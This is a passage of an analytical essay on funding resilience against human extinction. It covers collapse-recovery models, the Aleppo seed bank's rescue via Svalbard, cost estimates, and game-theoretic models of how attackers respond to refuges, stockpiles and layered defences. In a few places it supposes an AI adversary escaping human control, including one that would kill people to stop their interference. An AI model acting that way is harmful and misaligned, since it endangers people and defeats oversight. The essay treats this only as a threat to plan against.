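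A library for survivors should begin with tasks that a few dozen people can do, and it should be paired with people who already know how to do them, because reading about ploughing is a poor substitute for experience. Paying some people to keep practising these skills in remote places might help recovery more than a much larger archive would, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

### Modelling collapse and recovery

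In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) modelled how often a civilisation might collapse and recover over 1,000 years. They ran 200 simulations of each of ten imagined futures, which range from a stable, egalitarian world to an authoritarian one short of resources.

A civilisation in the model starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a set number of years before restarting with part of its original stock. The main outcome is the share of the 1,000 years in which the civilisation is active.

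In one 1,000-year scenario, the stock starts at 800 units, yearly use is 1.3 units, dormancy lasts 70 years and each recovery restores 35% of the original stock. The first collapse comes after about 615 years. After dormancy, the restored stock of 280 units lasts about 215 years before a second collapse. The civilisation is active for 86% of the 1,000 years. If recovery restores 60% of the stock instead, the second collapse falls outside the 1,000 years and the active share rises to 93%. Cutting dormancy from 70 years to 35 also raises the active share to 93%, although the second collapse still occurs within the period.

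Blanco and colleagues varied one input at a time in the seven futures where collapse always happened. The rate of resource use and the fraction restored after a collapse generally had the largest effects, except in one high-risk future, where the 0.5% annual chance of disaster mattered most. Some responses had sharp thresholds, so a small improvement could matter a great deal in one situation and hardly at all in another.

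Blanco and colleagues think the result supports seed vaults and "recovery kits" of essential knowledge for rebuilding. They also warn that survivors might find a kit but not understand it, which would lengthen the dormant period.

The equations give weaker support than this suggests. The fraction that matters so much is a fraction of resources. The share of technology that survives a collapse barely affects the results, because technology in the model never helps to find or save resources. A kit that preserved only knowledge would therefore have almost no effect in the model unless the analyst assumed it also restored resources or shortened dormancy.

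A funder can also learn little about extinction from the model, because it assumes that recovery follows every collapse. Its inputs are assumed rather than measured, and none has a price. It is most useful for identifying which quantities an analyst should estimate: the resources survivors would have, how long they would take to reorganise, and how soon another disaster would interrupt them.

### The Aleppo seed collection

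One seed collection that could help farming recover after a catastrophe has already survived a war. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept about 141,000 seed samples at Tel Hadia, near Aleppo in Syria, including traditional varieties and wild relatives of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas. Plant breeders use such collections to find traits like resistance to drought or disease.

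Between 2008 and 2014, ICARDA sent duplicates of 116,476 seed samples, about 80% of its collection, to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store in the permafrost of a Norwegian Arctic island. The head of ICARDA's gene bank told Nature Asia that political instability was not the original reason for the deposits. Staff kept sending seeds after the Syrian war began, until they had to leave.

According to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019), ICARDA withdrew duplicates in 2015, 2017 and 2019 and used them to start again at new gene banks in Lebanon and Morocco. The seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well. By 2020 ICARDA had returned about 81,000 fresh duplicates to Svalbard.

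The Italian Trade Agency's *Rehabilitation of ICARDA's Gene Bank in Syria Boosts Food Security* (2026) describes looting and extensive destruction at Tel Hadia, and cites an ICARDA official who says all the samples in the original collection there were lost. Without copies elsewhere, much of the collection might have disappeared for good.

The rescue was also slow, although most of the world was at peace. Each packet from Svalbard held only a small number of seeds, so ICARDA had to grow them for several seasons before it could supply anyone else. It expected the work to continue until 2030 or later. The rescue relied on aircraft, foreign donors, trained staff and two host countries. An isolated village after a global catastrophe might have none of these, so small stores of ordinary crop seed nearby would be more useful to it than a complete genetic library in the Arctic.

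The war is a good test of whether distant copies can survive the violent loss of the original. It is a much weaker test of whether they would survive an attacker who wants to prevent recovery, because nobody was trying to destroy the copies in Svalbard.

### What rebuilding might cost

Existing cost estimates mainly cover research and planning. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues examine preparations for a world without power or factories, where most resilient foods would fail. They estimate a 50% to 88% chance that a programme of about $40 million would be more cost-effective than AI safety, but add that AI safety deserves more money in total.

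Budgets for similar work give a rough check on these sums. Pilot plants for new chemical processes usually cost $1 million to $20 million each, and an international agricultural research centre costs $20 million to $50 million a year. A programme of $40 million to $80 million could fund several pilot plants, or one such centre for a year or two. That seems enough to test a few foods, but not to prepare the world to produce them.

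Figures for other rebuilding measures are harder to find. In the Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault*, an ICARDA curator calls the costs of depositing and moving seeds small compared with the seeds' value to future food supplies, but gives no figure. There seem to be no published estimates of what it would cost to reduce extinction risk with knowledge banks, simple tools or training in subsistence skills.

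A funder can still estimate the maximum value of such a measure. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 5%, the chance that survivors then fail to recover is 1%, and a network of small libraries and seed stores would cut that 1% by a hundredth. The network would then reduce extinction risk by five in a million. Grilo's bunker costs $30 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, so at that rate the network would be worth up to $150 million.

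The last cut of a hundredth is the least certain of these numbers, and a small trial could improve the estimate. For perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, a funder could give a draft recovery kit to several groups of untrained volunteers and see how many could grow a crop, make clean water and repair their tools with no other guidance.

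## Testing whether a measure still works against a deliberate attack

A trial with volunteers could show whether a recovery kit helps people start again after a disaster. It could not show whether the kit would help after an attack by someone who wanted nobody to recover. The carry-over factor, k, puts a number on that difference:

k = (proportional cut in extinction risk from deliberate threats) / (proportional cut in extinction risk from non-deliberate hazards)

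A refuge that halves the risk from natural disasters and accidents but cuts the risk from attackers by only 5% has a k of 0.1. A measure that cuts both risks by the same percentage has a k of 1. A measure has a negative k if it makes deliberate extinction more likely, for example because governments that feel safer neglect prevention.

If a measure cuts the extinction risk from non-deliberate hazards (R_n) by a proportion r, and the risk from deliberate threats (R_d) by k × r, the total reduction in risk is r × (R_n + k × R_d). When R_d is ten times R_n, an analyst who assumes that k is 1 when it is 0.1 overstates the total reduction by a factor of 5.5.

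The factor k depends on which catastrophes make up the deliberate and non-deliberate risks, as well as on intent. Suppose respirators cut the extinction risk from natural pandemics by 50% and from deliberate ones by 40%. The like-for-like k is then 0.8. If pandemics make up 20% of all non-deliberate extinction risk and 60% of all deliberate extinction risk, respirators cut total non-deliberate risk by 10% and total deliberate risk by 24%, so the overall k is 2.4. A funder needs the overall k to value a purchase, but it is easier to estimate the like-for-like k and then multiply it by the ratio of the two shares, which is 3 here.

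Nobody seems to have measured k for a refuge, a stockpile or a recovery investment. The nearest published figures are Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two assumptions about better health systems. The ratio between the two assumptions is 0.05, but it reflects the size of the event as well as the intent behind it.

### Five questions

An analyst can start with a like-for-like k of 1 and ask what would lower it.

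1. Does the measure work by a physical principle that holds whatever the cause? Filters do, but vaccines do not, and an attacker can choose the disease. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, warn that analysts usually overestimate a defence if they add it to their model and leave the threat unchanged. A broad physical principle reduces this error because it leaves an attacker fewer alternatives.

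2. Is it spread out or concentrated? If ten seed stores each have an even chance of surviving an attack, and their fates are independent, at least one survives 99.9% of the time. If all ten depend on the same power supply or the same staff, the chance may be close to 50%. The number that must survive also matters. One seed store may be enough to restart farming, but a country that loses nine-tenths of its respirators has lost most of its protection.

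3. Does it depend on not being noticed? An asteroid cannot look for a shelter. A secret refuge may work well against an attacker who never hears of it, but builders, suppliers, staff and donors all have to know something. If the secret has a 2% chance of getting out each year, it has about a one in three chance of getting out within 20 years. The owner may not find out when it does.

4. Does protection outlast the threat, or must the threat end first? A refuge with two years of food helps if people can safely leave within two years. Seeds and tools are different, since they can wait for decades but do nothing until survivors can farm in the open. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. Survivors who have used up everything to get through the first may have nothing left for the second.

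5. Does publishing it help the attacker more than the public? Instructions for sealing a bedroom are useless if nobody has read them, whereas few people outside a refuge need to know its address. Publicity can also discourage an attack. Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can be "informed, deceived, deterred, or distracted", as GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* puts it. One chapter of *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, on transport networks, found that the visibility of protective measures significantly affects their expected benefit. A funder can often publish a design and its test results but keep locations private.

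The questions overlap, so multiplying five scores would count some weaknesses twice. A short chain of conditional estimates is safer. For a refuge facing a one-time attack, an analyst might estimate a 0.9 chance that its protection applies to the deliberate version of a hazard, a 0.7 chance that the refuge stays intact despite the attacker's planning, and a 0.8 chance that its supplies then last long enough. Each figure is relative to the same hazard arising by accident. Multiplying the three figures gives a k of about 0.5.

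Any such estimate needs a wide uncertainty range. *How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), a critique of probabilistic risk assessment, stresses that the chance of an attack may depend on information that the attacker has and the analyst lacks. The chance that a refuge survives an attack may also depend on such information.

### Ratings for four kinds of measure

The ratings below are based on judgement. The second column rates how well each measure works against the non-deliberate hazards it suits best, because k compares its effectiveness against the other threats with this baseline. The last two columns rate the like-for-like k as high (above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) or low (below 0.3).

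| Measure | Non-deliberate hazard (baseline strength) | One-time attack (k) | Persistent adversary (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuges | Weak: occupants may survive, but usually so do many people outside | Medium: isolation works whatever the cause, but refuges are few and the attacker may know of them | Low: a refuge depends on staying unnoticed, and its supplies may run out before the threat ends |
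| Respirators | Moderate: they keep essential workers going in an airborne pandemic, if delivery and training work | High: filters work on particles of any origin, and thousands of workplaces can hold them | Low: filters wear out, and they protect against only one kind of hazard |
| Resilient foods | Moderate: they could replace lost harvests, but only if production grows fast enough | Medium to high: they grow the same way whatever ruined the harvest, but many need industry that an attack could damage | Low: factories and transport would have to keep running for years while the adversary remained active |
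| Rebuilding assets, such as seeds, tools and practical skills | Moderate: they could speed recovery, but nobody has shown how well untrained survivors would use them | High: copies are cheap to spread widely, and survivors need them mainly after the attack has ended | Low: survivors cannot rebuild openly until the adversary stops, though some copies could wait |

A high k does not make a measure worth funding. If a seed store reduces natural extinction risk by one part in a million and its effect carries over perfectly, it also reduces deliberate risk by one part in a million. A refuge with a medium k may also have a high overall k, because Beckstead's survey of catastrophes found so few natural ones in which a refuge would matter.

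The resilient-foods ratings are the least certain because the technology is still developing. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that in the worst case industrial foods might replace farming before existing supplies run out, but this is "by no means guaranteed". It also predicts that producers would expand a technology faster if it were already widely used before the disaster. Ordinary commercial use would therefore improve the baseline. It might also improve k, because many working factories in different countries are less concentrated than a few emergency ones.

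The same study lists the minimum equipment for small-scale production as an open research question. If a village could make resilient foods without a large factory, production would depend less on industry and be easier to spread across many sites. This research might cost little more than work on large plants, and would make resilient foods more useful after an attack.

Design also matters for rebuilding assets. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that organisations should develop recovery capacity and independent backups before a crisis, because unexpected combinations of failures can defeat several protections at once. They also want organisations to be able to keep working when AI-dependent systems become unavailable or unsafe. Printed manuals and people who practise the skills would meet that requirement, but a recovery library that needs a network connection or an AI assistant would not, nor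 would plans for a power cut that exist only on computers.

### Attacks that end and attacks that continue

After a one-time attack, no one is directing the hazard, so people who can wait long enough in shelter may come out after the danger has passed. The main exception is a hazard that never goes away, as might be true of mirror bacteria.

Surviving an attack by a persistent adversary only gives people more time, and the value of that time depends on whether someone can use it to stop the adversary or whether the adversary might fail on its own.

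A simple model shows how much this matters. Let h be the average yearly rate at which the threat reaches the last survivors, and s the yearly rate at which the adversary is likely to be stopped or fail. If both rates are constant, the chance that extinction comes first is

h / (h + s)

Suppose that h, the annual rate at which an attack reaches survivors, is 1 without a refuge and 0.5 with one. For comparison, a natural hazard that reaches survivors at the same rates but ends after exactly one year causes extinction with probability 1 − exp(−h). All these inputs are invented.

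| Threat | Chance of extinction without refuge | Chance with refuge | Proportional cut | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazard that ends after a year | 63% | 39% | 38% | – |
| Adversary that stops after one year on average | 50% | 33% | 33% | 0.88 |
| Adversary that stops after 20 years on average | 95% | 91% | 5% | 0.12 |
| Adversary that never stops | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The refuge halves h in every row, yet k ranges from 0 to 0.88. The low rating for refuges in the earlier table therefore assumes that stopping a persistent adversary would take much longer than a year. The model also assumes that the refuge can operate indefinitely. A refuge with two years of supplies does little against an adversary that takes 20 years to stop.

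A funder worried about this kind of threat should therefore ask who would be able to stop it. A hundred people busy growing food underground probably could not, but a country that kept its power stations, laboratories and armed forces running might. Respirators and food reserves could thus raise s as well as lower h, provided they kept enough skilled people at work early on. The ratings do not capture this advantage over a hidden refuge.

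An adversary might also stop without anyone defeating it. If the RAND team is right that an AI's infrastructure would fail without enough people to run it, people might survive by hiding for a few years.

Planning for this situation is recent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with response and resilience, cites a 2025 RAND paper that argued for planning how to respond if people lose control of an AI system. Such planning could make refuges and stockpiles more valuable without adding to them, because the extra time they provide is more useful to survivors who have a way to stop the adversary.

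### Intentional nuclear war and resilient foods

A measure can still work against one kind of deliberate threat but not another. Governments that start a nuclear war on purpose normally want to defeat an enemy, not to kill everyone. Smoke would block the sun the same way whether the war began by choice or by mistake, so food preparations that work after an accidental war should mostly work after a deliberate one.

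The survey version of the resilient-foods model by Denkenberger and colleagues counts only inadvertent nuclear war, with an average probability of 0.6% a year. Multiplying the model's average inputs implies that preparation that stays useful for 20 years saves about 1.5% of humanity's long-term potential through its effect on such wars. Suppose, for illustration, intentional war adds another 0.3% a year and does the same harm.

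| k for intentional war | Potential saved | Cost per millionth of potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | $5,300 |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | $4,200 |
| 1 | 2.3% | $3,500 |

With full carry-over, the benefit from preparing for nuclear war rises by half. The value of the whole programme rises by only 20% to 25%, because at least half of its benefit in this version comes from preparing for smaller food shortfalls.

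The gain depends on the food system not being a target. If one side set out to starve the other, k could fall well below 1. The countries at war could also be the ones with the most food factories, but that could happen in an accidental war too, so it should already lower the model's estimate of how much harm preparation prevents. Moral hazard is more specific to intentional war, because it could make such a war more likely but would hardly affect the chance of a false alarm.

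Uncertainty about the rate of war matters at least as much as k. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) uses a rate from the literature of about 0.3% a year for full-scale nuclear war. That is half the survey version's rate for inadvertent war alone. If the inadvertent rate were also 0.3%, adding intentional war with full carry-over would only bring the benefit back to 1.5%.

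Resilient foods may not work as well against someone who wanted human extinction. Such an attacker would have a reason to care whether the survivors could eat, while most governments at war would not once they had won.

### The all-hazards approach

Emergency planners have long favoured an all-hazards approach, which looks for protections that work against every type of emergency, including accidents, natural disasters and attacks. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *National Protection Framework* (2016) offered a "unifying approach" to terrorism, natural disasters and other threats. Similarly, the European Commission's first stockpiling strategy calls for reserves of medicines, generators and raw materials to prepare for invasion, a pandemic or a natural disaster, according to Avaz's *Evropska komisija*.

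An essay on the Risk and Resilience Hub describes all-hazards planning as a set of plans, for tasks such as evacuation and shelter, that officials can adapt to each emergency. Supporters do not necessarily believe that one plan fits everything. The approach is sensible for tasks that most emergencies share, because people need water and somewhere to sleep whether a flood or a bomb has driven them from home.

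Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, object that the approach does not explicitly consider how terrorists analyse defences and respond to them, and that it tends to concentrate on emergency response more than on prevention. Their objection applies more to budgets than to evacuation plans. A town can use the same shelter after any disaster, but a government may protect the wrong things if it divides its money as though attackers did not adapt to its defences, which in the terms used here means assuming that k is 1.

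The United States has recently moved away from all-hazards planning. A March 2025 White House order told officials to recommend how to shift critical infrastructure policy from all-hazards to "risk-informed" planning. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* went further in June 2026, stating that the existing approach "has reached the limit of its utility". In October, the country's infrastructure security agency, CISA, published a strategy that gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*.

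These changes only partly answer Zhuang and Bier. The national strategy mainly criticizes the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers and states' heavy reliance on the federal government. It also calls for officials to measure risk through realistic assessments, not "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An official could easily read that as a reason to leave out human extinction. Spending might then follow intelligence about attackers more closely but still not address the attackers who matter most for extinction risk.

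Britain still lists attacks and accidents together in one National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes seven risks added in July 2026, including cyberattacks on water infrastructure and the failure of digital systems. Planners can keep the two kinds of risk distinct within a single list by estimating separately how well each measure works against attacks and against accidents.

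### When joint protection is worth buying

*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) models a defender who can buy protection against natural disasters only, terrorism only, or both at once. Nature is passive in the model, but the terrorist chooses how hard to attack. The paper covers cases where the defender and the terrorist act at the same time and cases where either acts first.

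When joint protection is cheap enough, the defender buys only that. As its price rises, the defender also buys whichever form of separate protection is more cost-effective. Once a unit of joint protection costs more than a unit of each separate form combined, the defender stops buying joint protection.

Suppose a unit of protection costs $3 million against natural disasters alone and $5 million against attackers alone, so buying both separately costs $8 million. If the defender needs both, a joint unit is worth buying at $6 million, which saves $2 million, but not at $9 million.

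This rule suits a joint measure that works fully against both threats. A refuge or food programme with partial carry-over replaces one unit of natural-disaster protection but only k units of protection against attackers. The most a funder should pay for it is therefore

$3 million + k × $5 million

At a price of $6 million, the joint measure is worth buying only if k is above 0.6. A measure with a k of 0.8 is clearly worth buying, while one with a k of 0.2 is worth only $4 million. Here k must be the ratio of units, so it equals the carry-over factor only if a unit means the same proportional cut in each risk.

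The comparison also works only if separate protection is available. A funder can buy asteroid detection for natural hazards and better policing for attackers, but may find nothing that serves only to keep people alive after an attack. In that case, the $5 million price means little, and the funder has to compare the joint measure directly with prevention.

*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) models a defender whose resources can each work against several types of attack, while the attacker needs a specialised resource for each type. This is closer than earlier models to the position of a funder choosing among respirators, food and refuges, each of which covers a different set of threats. But the attacker in the model also has a limited budget to divide among types of attack, so the value of each defence depends on where the attacker spends.

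## Modelling an attacker who responds to the defences

Some budget models give an attack a fixed yearly probability, as they would a storm. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) does this for the state of Iowa. Its model covers 16 hazards, including tornadoes (64% yearly chance), bomb attacks (2.4%) and cyberattacks (2.1%), and selects the projects that reduce expected losses most within a budget. A project can lower the chance of a bombing, but the model does not include the possibility of would-be bombers switching to another kind of attack.

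This probably does little harm in Iowa, where drought, floods and disease account for most of the expected loss. It matters more for human extinction, because deliberate threats may make up most of that risk.

### Why a fixed probability misleads

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that an attacker may know the defender's risk estimates and act on them. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences there, and the bottom two, which look unlikely to work. Choosing the third would make the ranking wrong. A different attacker might attempt whatever the experts thought most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking correct even if the experts had drawn it up at random.

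Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do research too. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the death toll of one plan to 100,000, or of both plans to 200,000 each. An analyst who relies on these probabilities expects the attacker to choose B and spends the whole budget defending against it.

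The table gives the expected number of lives saved by each choice. The figures in its last row follow from the same assumptions.

| What the attacker can learn before acting | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the plan | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 378,000 | 576,000 |

An attacker who learns that B would fail switches to A, which is undefended. A defender who can't tell which row applies should compare the worst cases. Defending only against B could leave 342,000 expected deaths, while defending against both leaves at most 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust choice when the attacker may know things the defender does not.

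Attackers also choose when to act. Someone who waits until an attack has a 90% chance of working will succeed more often than someone who acts at 30%, so the success rate of impatient attackers understates a patient attacker's chance of success.

Historical records can mislead for a related reason. In a hypothetical record that Brown and Cox construct, 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks did, which seems to make A the greater danger. But both groups of attackers in the record did better with B. Skilled attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while unskilled attackers succeeded 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. A had the higher overall success rate because skilled attackers had mostly used A and unskilled attackers had mostly used B. Better defences against A would push both groups towards B. This is another reason to distrust estimates of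 extinction risk that extrapolate from small attacks, since the people who carried those out were probably a different kind of attacker from those who would attempt extinction.

### Effort as a choice

Zhuang and Bier replace the fixed probability with an attacker who chooses how much effort to put into each target. The defender chooses how much to spend on protecting each target from attack and, separately, from natural disaster. Effort raises the chance of damage and protection lowers it, both with diminishing returns. The attacker's payoff is the expected value of the damage minus the cost of the effort. The defender's loss is the expected damage from both causes plus the cost of protection.

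The model covers two kinds of timing. In the simultaneous game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, which fits a secret refuge. In the sequential game, the defender builds first and the attacker sees the result before choosing, which fits a public stockpile. The solution to each game is an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

More defence can either raise or lower the attacker's effort in the sequential game. If defences are weak and the attacker values success highly, the attacker may respond to extra protection by working harder. If defences are already strong, the attacker may decide that further effort is not worthwhile. An analyst who holds effort constant will therefore overestimate what protection achieves in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

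Building openly can also deter an attack completely, which secrecy cannot. In one numerical case, the defender in the simultaneous game spends about 1.3 units, and the attacker still has about a 0.5% chance of success. In the sequential game, the defender spends 1.5 units and the attacker doesn't try. Complete deterrence is impossible in the simultaneous game unless the target never interested the attacker, because a defender who was sure that no attack was coming would have no reason to pay for protection, and an attack would become worthwhile again.

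### A worked example

A simplified version of their model shows how large these effects can be. Let a be the attacker's effort, D the defence and w the value that the attacker places on success, all in the same units. The attack succeeds with probability

a / (a + D)

so the attacker's expected payoff is w × a / (a + D) − a. The attacker keeps adding effort until one more unit brings exactly one more unit of expected gain, which happens when

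wD / (a + D)² = 1

Solving for a gives the best effort, √(wD) − D. Putting that back into the first formula gives a success probability of 1 − √(D/w). Both results hold while D is below w, and once D reaches w, the best effort is zero.

In the table, w is 100. The last column gives the forecast of an analyst who sees an initial effort of 16 and assumes it will never change.

| Defence | Attacker's best effort | Actual chance of success | Forecast with effort of 16 |
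|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

Raising the defence from 4 to 25 cuts the attacker's chance of success to 0.50, not to 0.39 as the analyst expects, because the attacker responds by working harder. Effort peaks at this point, where D is a quarter of w. If the analyst then uses the new effort level of 25 to forecast the effect of raising the defence to 64, the forecast chance of success is 0.28. The true figure is 0.20, because the attacker now responds by reducing effort.

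If the attacker wants success far more, with w at 10,000, the best effort against a defence of 25 is 475, and the chance of success is 0.95. The defender would need a defence of 2,500 to lower that chance to 0.50. But if this attacker can put in only 16 units of effort, the chance of success at a defence of 25 is 0.39, however much the attacker wants to succeed. One more unit of defence then lowers the chance by about 0.009, compared with 0.001 against an attacker with no limit on effort.

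Against someone who wants extinction at almost any cost, defence therefore works mainly because the attacker's capacity is limited. Success depends on the ratio of effort to defence, so halving the attacker's capacity from 16 to 8 has the same effect as doubling the defence from 25 to 50. Either change lowers the chance of success from 0.39 to 0.24. If better technology instead multiplied the attacker's capacity by ten, the chance of success against a defence of 25 would rise to 0.86, so a refuge that looks strong today may not stay strong for the 20 years a funder expects to run it.

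The formula is too smooth for many real defences, such as a half-finished refuge or a barrier that holds up to a point and then fails completely. Zhuang and Bier acknowledge that returns may not diminish everywhere, and intend their model to give qualitative insight, not to set particular budgets.

### Deterrence by denial

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) includes a fixed cost of staging any attack, so an attacker is deterred when the expected gain is less than that cost. If staging an attack costs 5 units, an attacker who values success at 100 needs at least a 5% chance of success to make it worthwhile, while one who values success at 10,000 needs only 0.05%.

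Suppose a network of refuges cuts an attack's chance of causing extinction from 30% to 3%. That would deter the first of these attackers but not the second. The refuges would still be very valuable against the second, because the attack would be one-tenth as likely to succeed. A funder who doesn't believe that refuges will deter anyone can therefore still support them, but should not count fewer attempts as one of their benefits.

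Denial is more likely to work against agents that would cause extinction only as a means to something else. An AI that would kill people only to stop them interfering with it might choose a different approach if it expected some to survive and resist. It would have alternatives that an agent whose final aim is extinction would lack.

The threat of punishment is weaker still. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) explains that governments often cannot find terrorists, who have few assets they value for their own sake and may even welcome death. If an attacker wants everyone dead, including themselves, a government has nothing left to threaten.

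Keohane and Zeckhauser suggest that governments should think about an organisation's stock of capacity, which includes its money, weapons, knowledge, trained people and supporters. A government can reduce that stock directly, for example by breaking up the organisation, or it can slow the flow of new funds and recruits. They assume that expected damage grows faster than capacity, which would make each addition to the stock more dangerous than the one before. Large operations against the stock have economies of scale, while slowing the flow becomes harder as the easy opportunities run out. They therefore recommend steadily slowing the flow and occasionally making a major effort to reduce the stock.

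Refuges and food stores reduce the harm an attack does, which Keohane and Zeckhauser call amelioration, but they don't reduce the attacker's capacity. In the worked example, however, the same limit on capacity makes both amelioration and capacity reduction effective, so a funder has to compare the cost of halving the attacker's effort with the cost of doubling the defence. Knowledge is the hardest part of the attacker's capacity to reduce, because a government can seize money and equipment but cannot make people forget a published method.

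### Choosing which route to defend

An attacker may have several ways of trying to cause extinction, and a defender has to decide which to make harder. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares this decision with protection against chance events. It finds that the best policy is to spend where money has the most impact when the site harmed is random, but to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites when an adversary chooses the site. Both policies differ from the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk.

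An example with invented numbers shows why the answers differ. An easy route to extinction succeeds with probability 0.10 and a hard route with probability 0.04. One unit of money can reduce the easy route's probability by 0.01 or the hard route's by 0.03.

| Spending | Average of the two routes | The attacker's better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.10 |
| One unit on the easy route | 0.065 | 0.09 |
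| One unit on the hard route | 0.055 | 0.10 |

If chance picks either route equally often, the defender should spend on the hard route, where each unit reduces the risk three times as much. If an attacker picks, that money is wasted, because the attacker would take the easy route anyway. The defender should instead put the first six units into the easy route, which lowers its risk to 0.04. The two routes are then equally dangerous, so the defender should reduce both risks equally by putting three-quarters of each further unit into the easy route and a quarter into the hard one.

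A funder can test a proposed measure by checking whether an attacker could use an easier method that the measure does not affect. If so, even a large improvement against one method of attack is worth little. Broad measures such as respirators are less prone to this problem, though an attacker might still use something that isn't airborne.

### Attackers who are only partly strategic

The defender may not know whether the attacker will study the defences. Let q be the chance that the attacker does, and 1 − q the chance that the attacker picks a route at random. In the example, one unit spent on the easy route lowers the attacker's overall chance of success by 0.005 + 0.005q, and one unit spent on the hard route lowers it by 0.015 − 0.015q. The two are equal when q is one half, so the defender should protect the easy route if the attacker is more likely than not to study the defences.

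Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, examined this choice using estimated property losses in 47 American urban areas and a security budget of $675 million. Their strategic attacker sees how the government has divided the money and strikes where the expected loss is greatest. Their non-strategic attacker picks cities according to fixed probabilities, regardless of the defences. They then compared the mistake of treating every attacker as strategic with the mistake of treating none as strategic.

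Wrongly assuming a strategic attacker usually led to smaller losses than wrongly assuming a non-strategic one. In their main cases, assuming a strategic attacker led to losses no greater than the alternative unless the probability of a non-strategic attacker exceeded a threshold, which was never below 0.73. The threshold stayed above 0.58 when they varied the budget, although they acknowledge that it can fall below 0.5 in extreme cases. In the two-route example it is exactly 0.5, which shows how much it depends on the costs and probabilities involved.

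For extinction, the relevant proportion is strategic attackers' share of the risk, not their share of all attackers. Suppose 80% of would-be attackers ignore the defences and have a 0.1% chance of success, while the other 20% study them and have a 5% chance. The strategic minority then accounts for 93% of the risk, so a funder who planned for the typical attacker would be preparing for the less dangerous kind.

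### Defences in layers

Attackers can also respond to how a defender divides money between successive layers of defence. According to *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025), which uses data on school shootings, a defender should invest more in outer layers than inner ones when the risk is random. When the attacker is strategic, the defender should instead divide the money so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one layer over another.

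That result needs adjusting for extinction, because an attacker must get past all of prevention, response and resilience, but can still choose how to divide effort among them. Suppose there are two layers, the attacker has 20 units of effort, the defender has 20 units of defence, and each layer follows the formula from the worked example. If the defender splits the units evenly, the attacker's best response is to do the same, and the chance of getting through both layers is 25%. If the defender puts 18 units into one layer and 2 into the other, the attacker does best by putting about 14 units into the strong layer, and gets through both 33% of the time. An analyst who assumed that the attacker would keep dividing effort evenly would forecast 30%.

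Barriers can also delay the attacker. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models an attacker who works through a network of security controls and can abandon one to try another. Success after a time T is worth e^(−λT) times as much as immediate success, where λ is the rate at which its value declines. If λ is instead the yearly rate at which attackers are stopped, the same expression gives the chance that nobody has stopped the attacker by time T. At 5% a year, a ten-year delay reduces the value of success by 39%.

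In this model, a defender who plans for an attacker following a simple rule of thumb can end up much worse off if the real attacker can change plans. This suggests that it is risky to test a refuge design only against the attack its builders had in mind.

### How real attackers have adapted

Airport security provides the best-known evidence of substitution, an attacker's switch to another target or method when a defender protects one. The United States began using metal detectors at its airports in early 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993) studied the effect on transnational terrorism in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. Hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages became more common. When the United States fortified its embassies, there were fewer sieges and, in the long run, more assassinations. The University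 of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complicated operations such as kidnappings.

Mathews and Lowenberg cite later research with a similar finding, that terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more as governments better protected official and military targets.

But substitution is not inevitable. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) studied groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. They found some displacement to other attacks, but also reductions in attacks that the detectors were not meant to prevent. Research on ordinary crime has often found similar spillover benefits.

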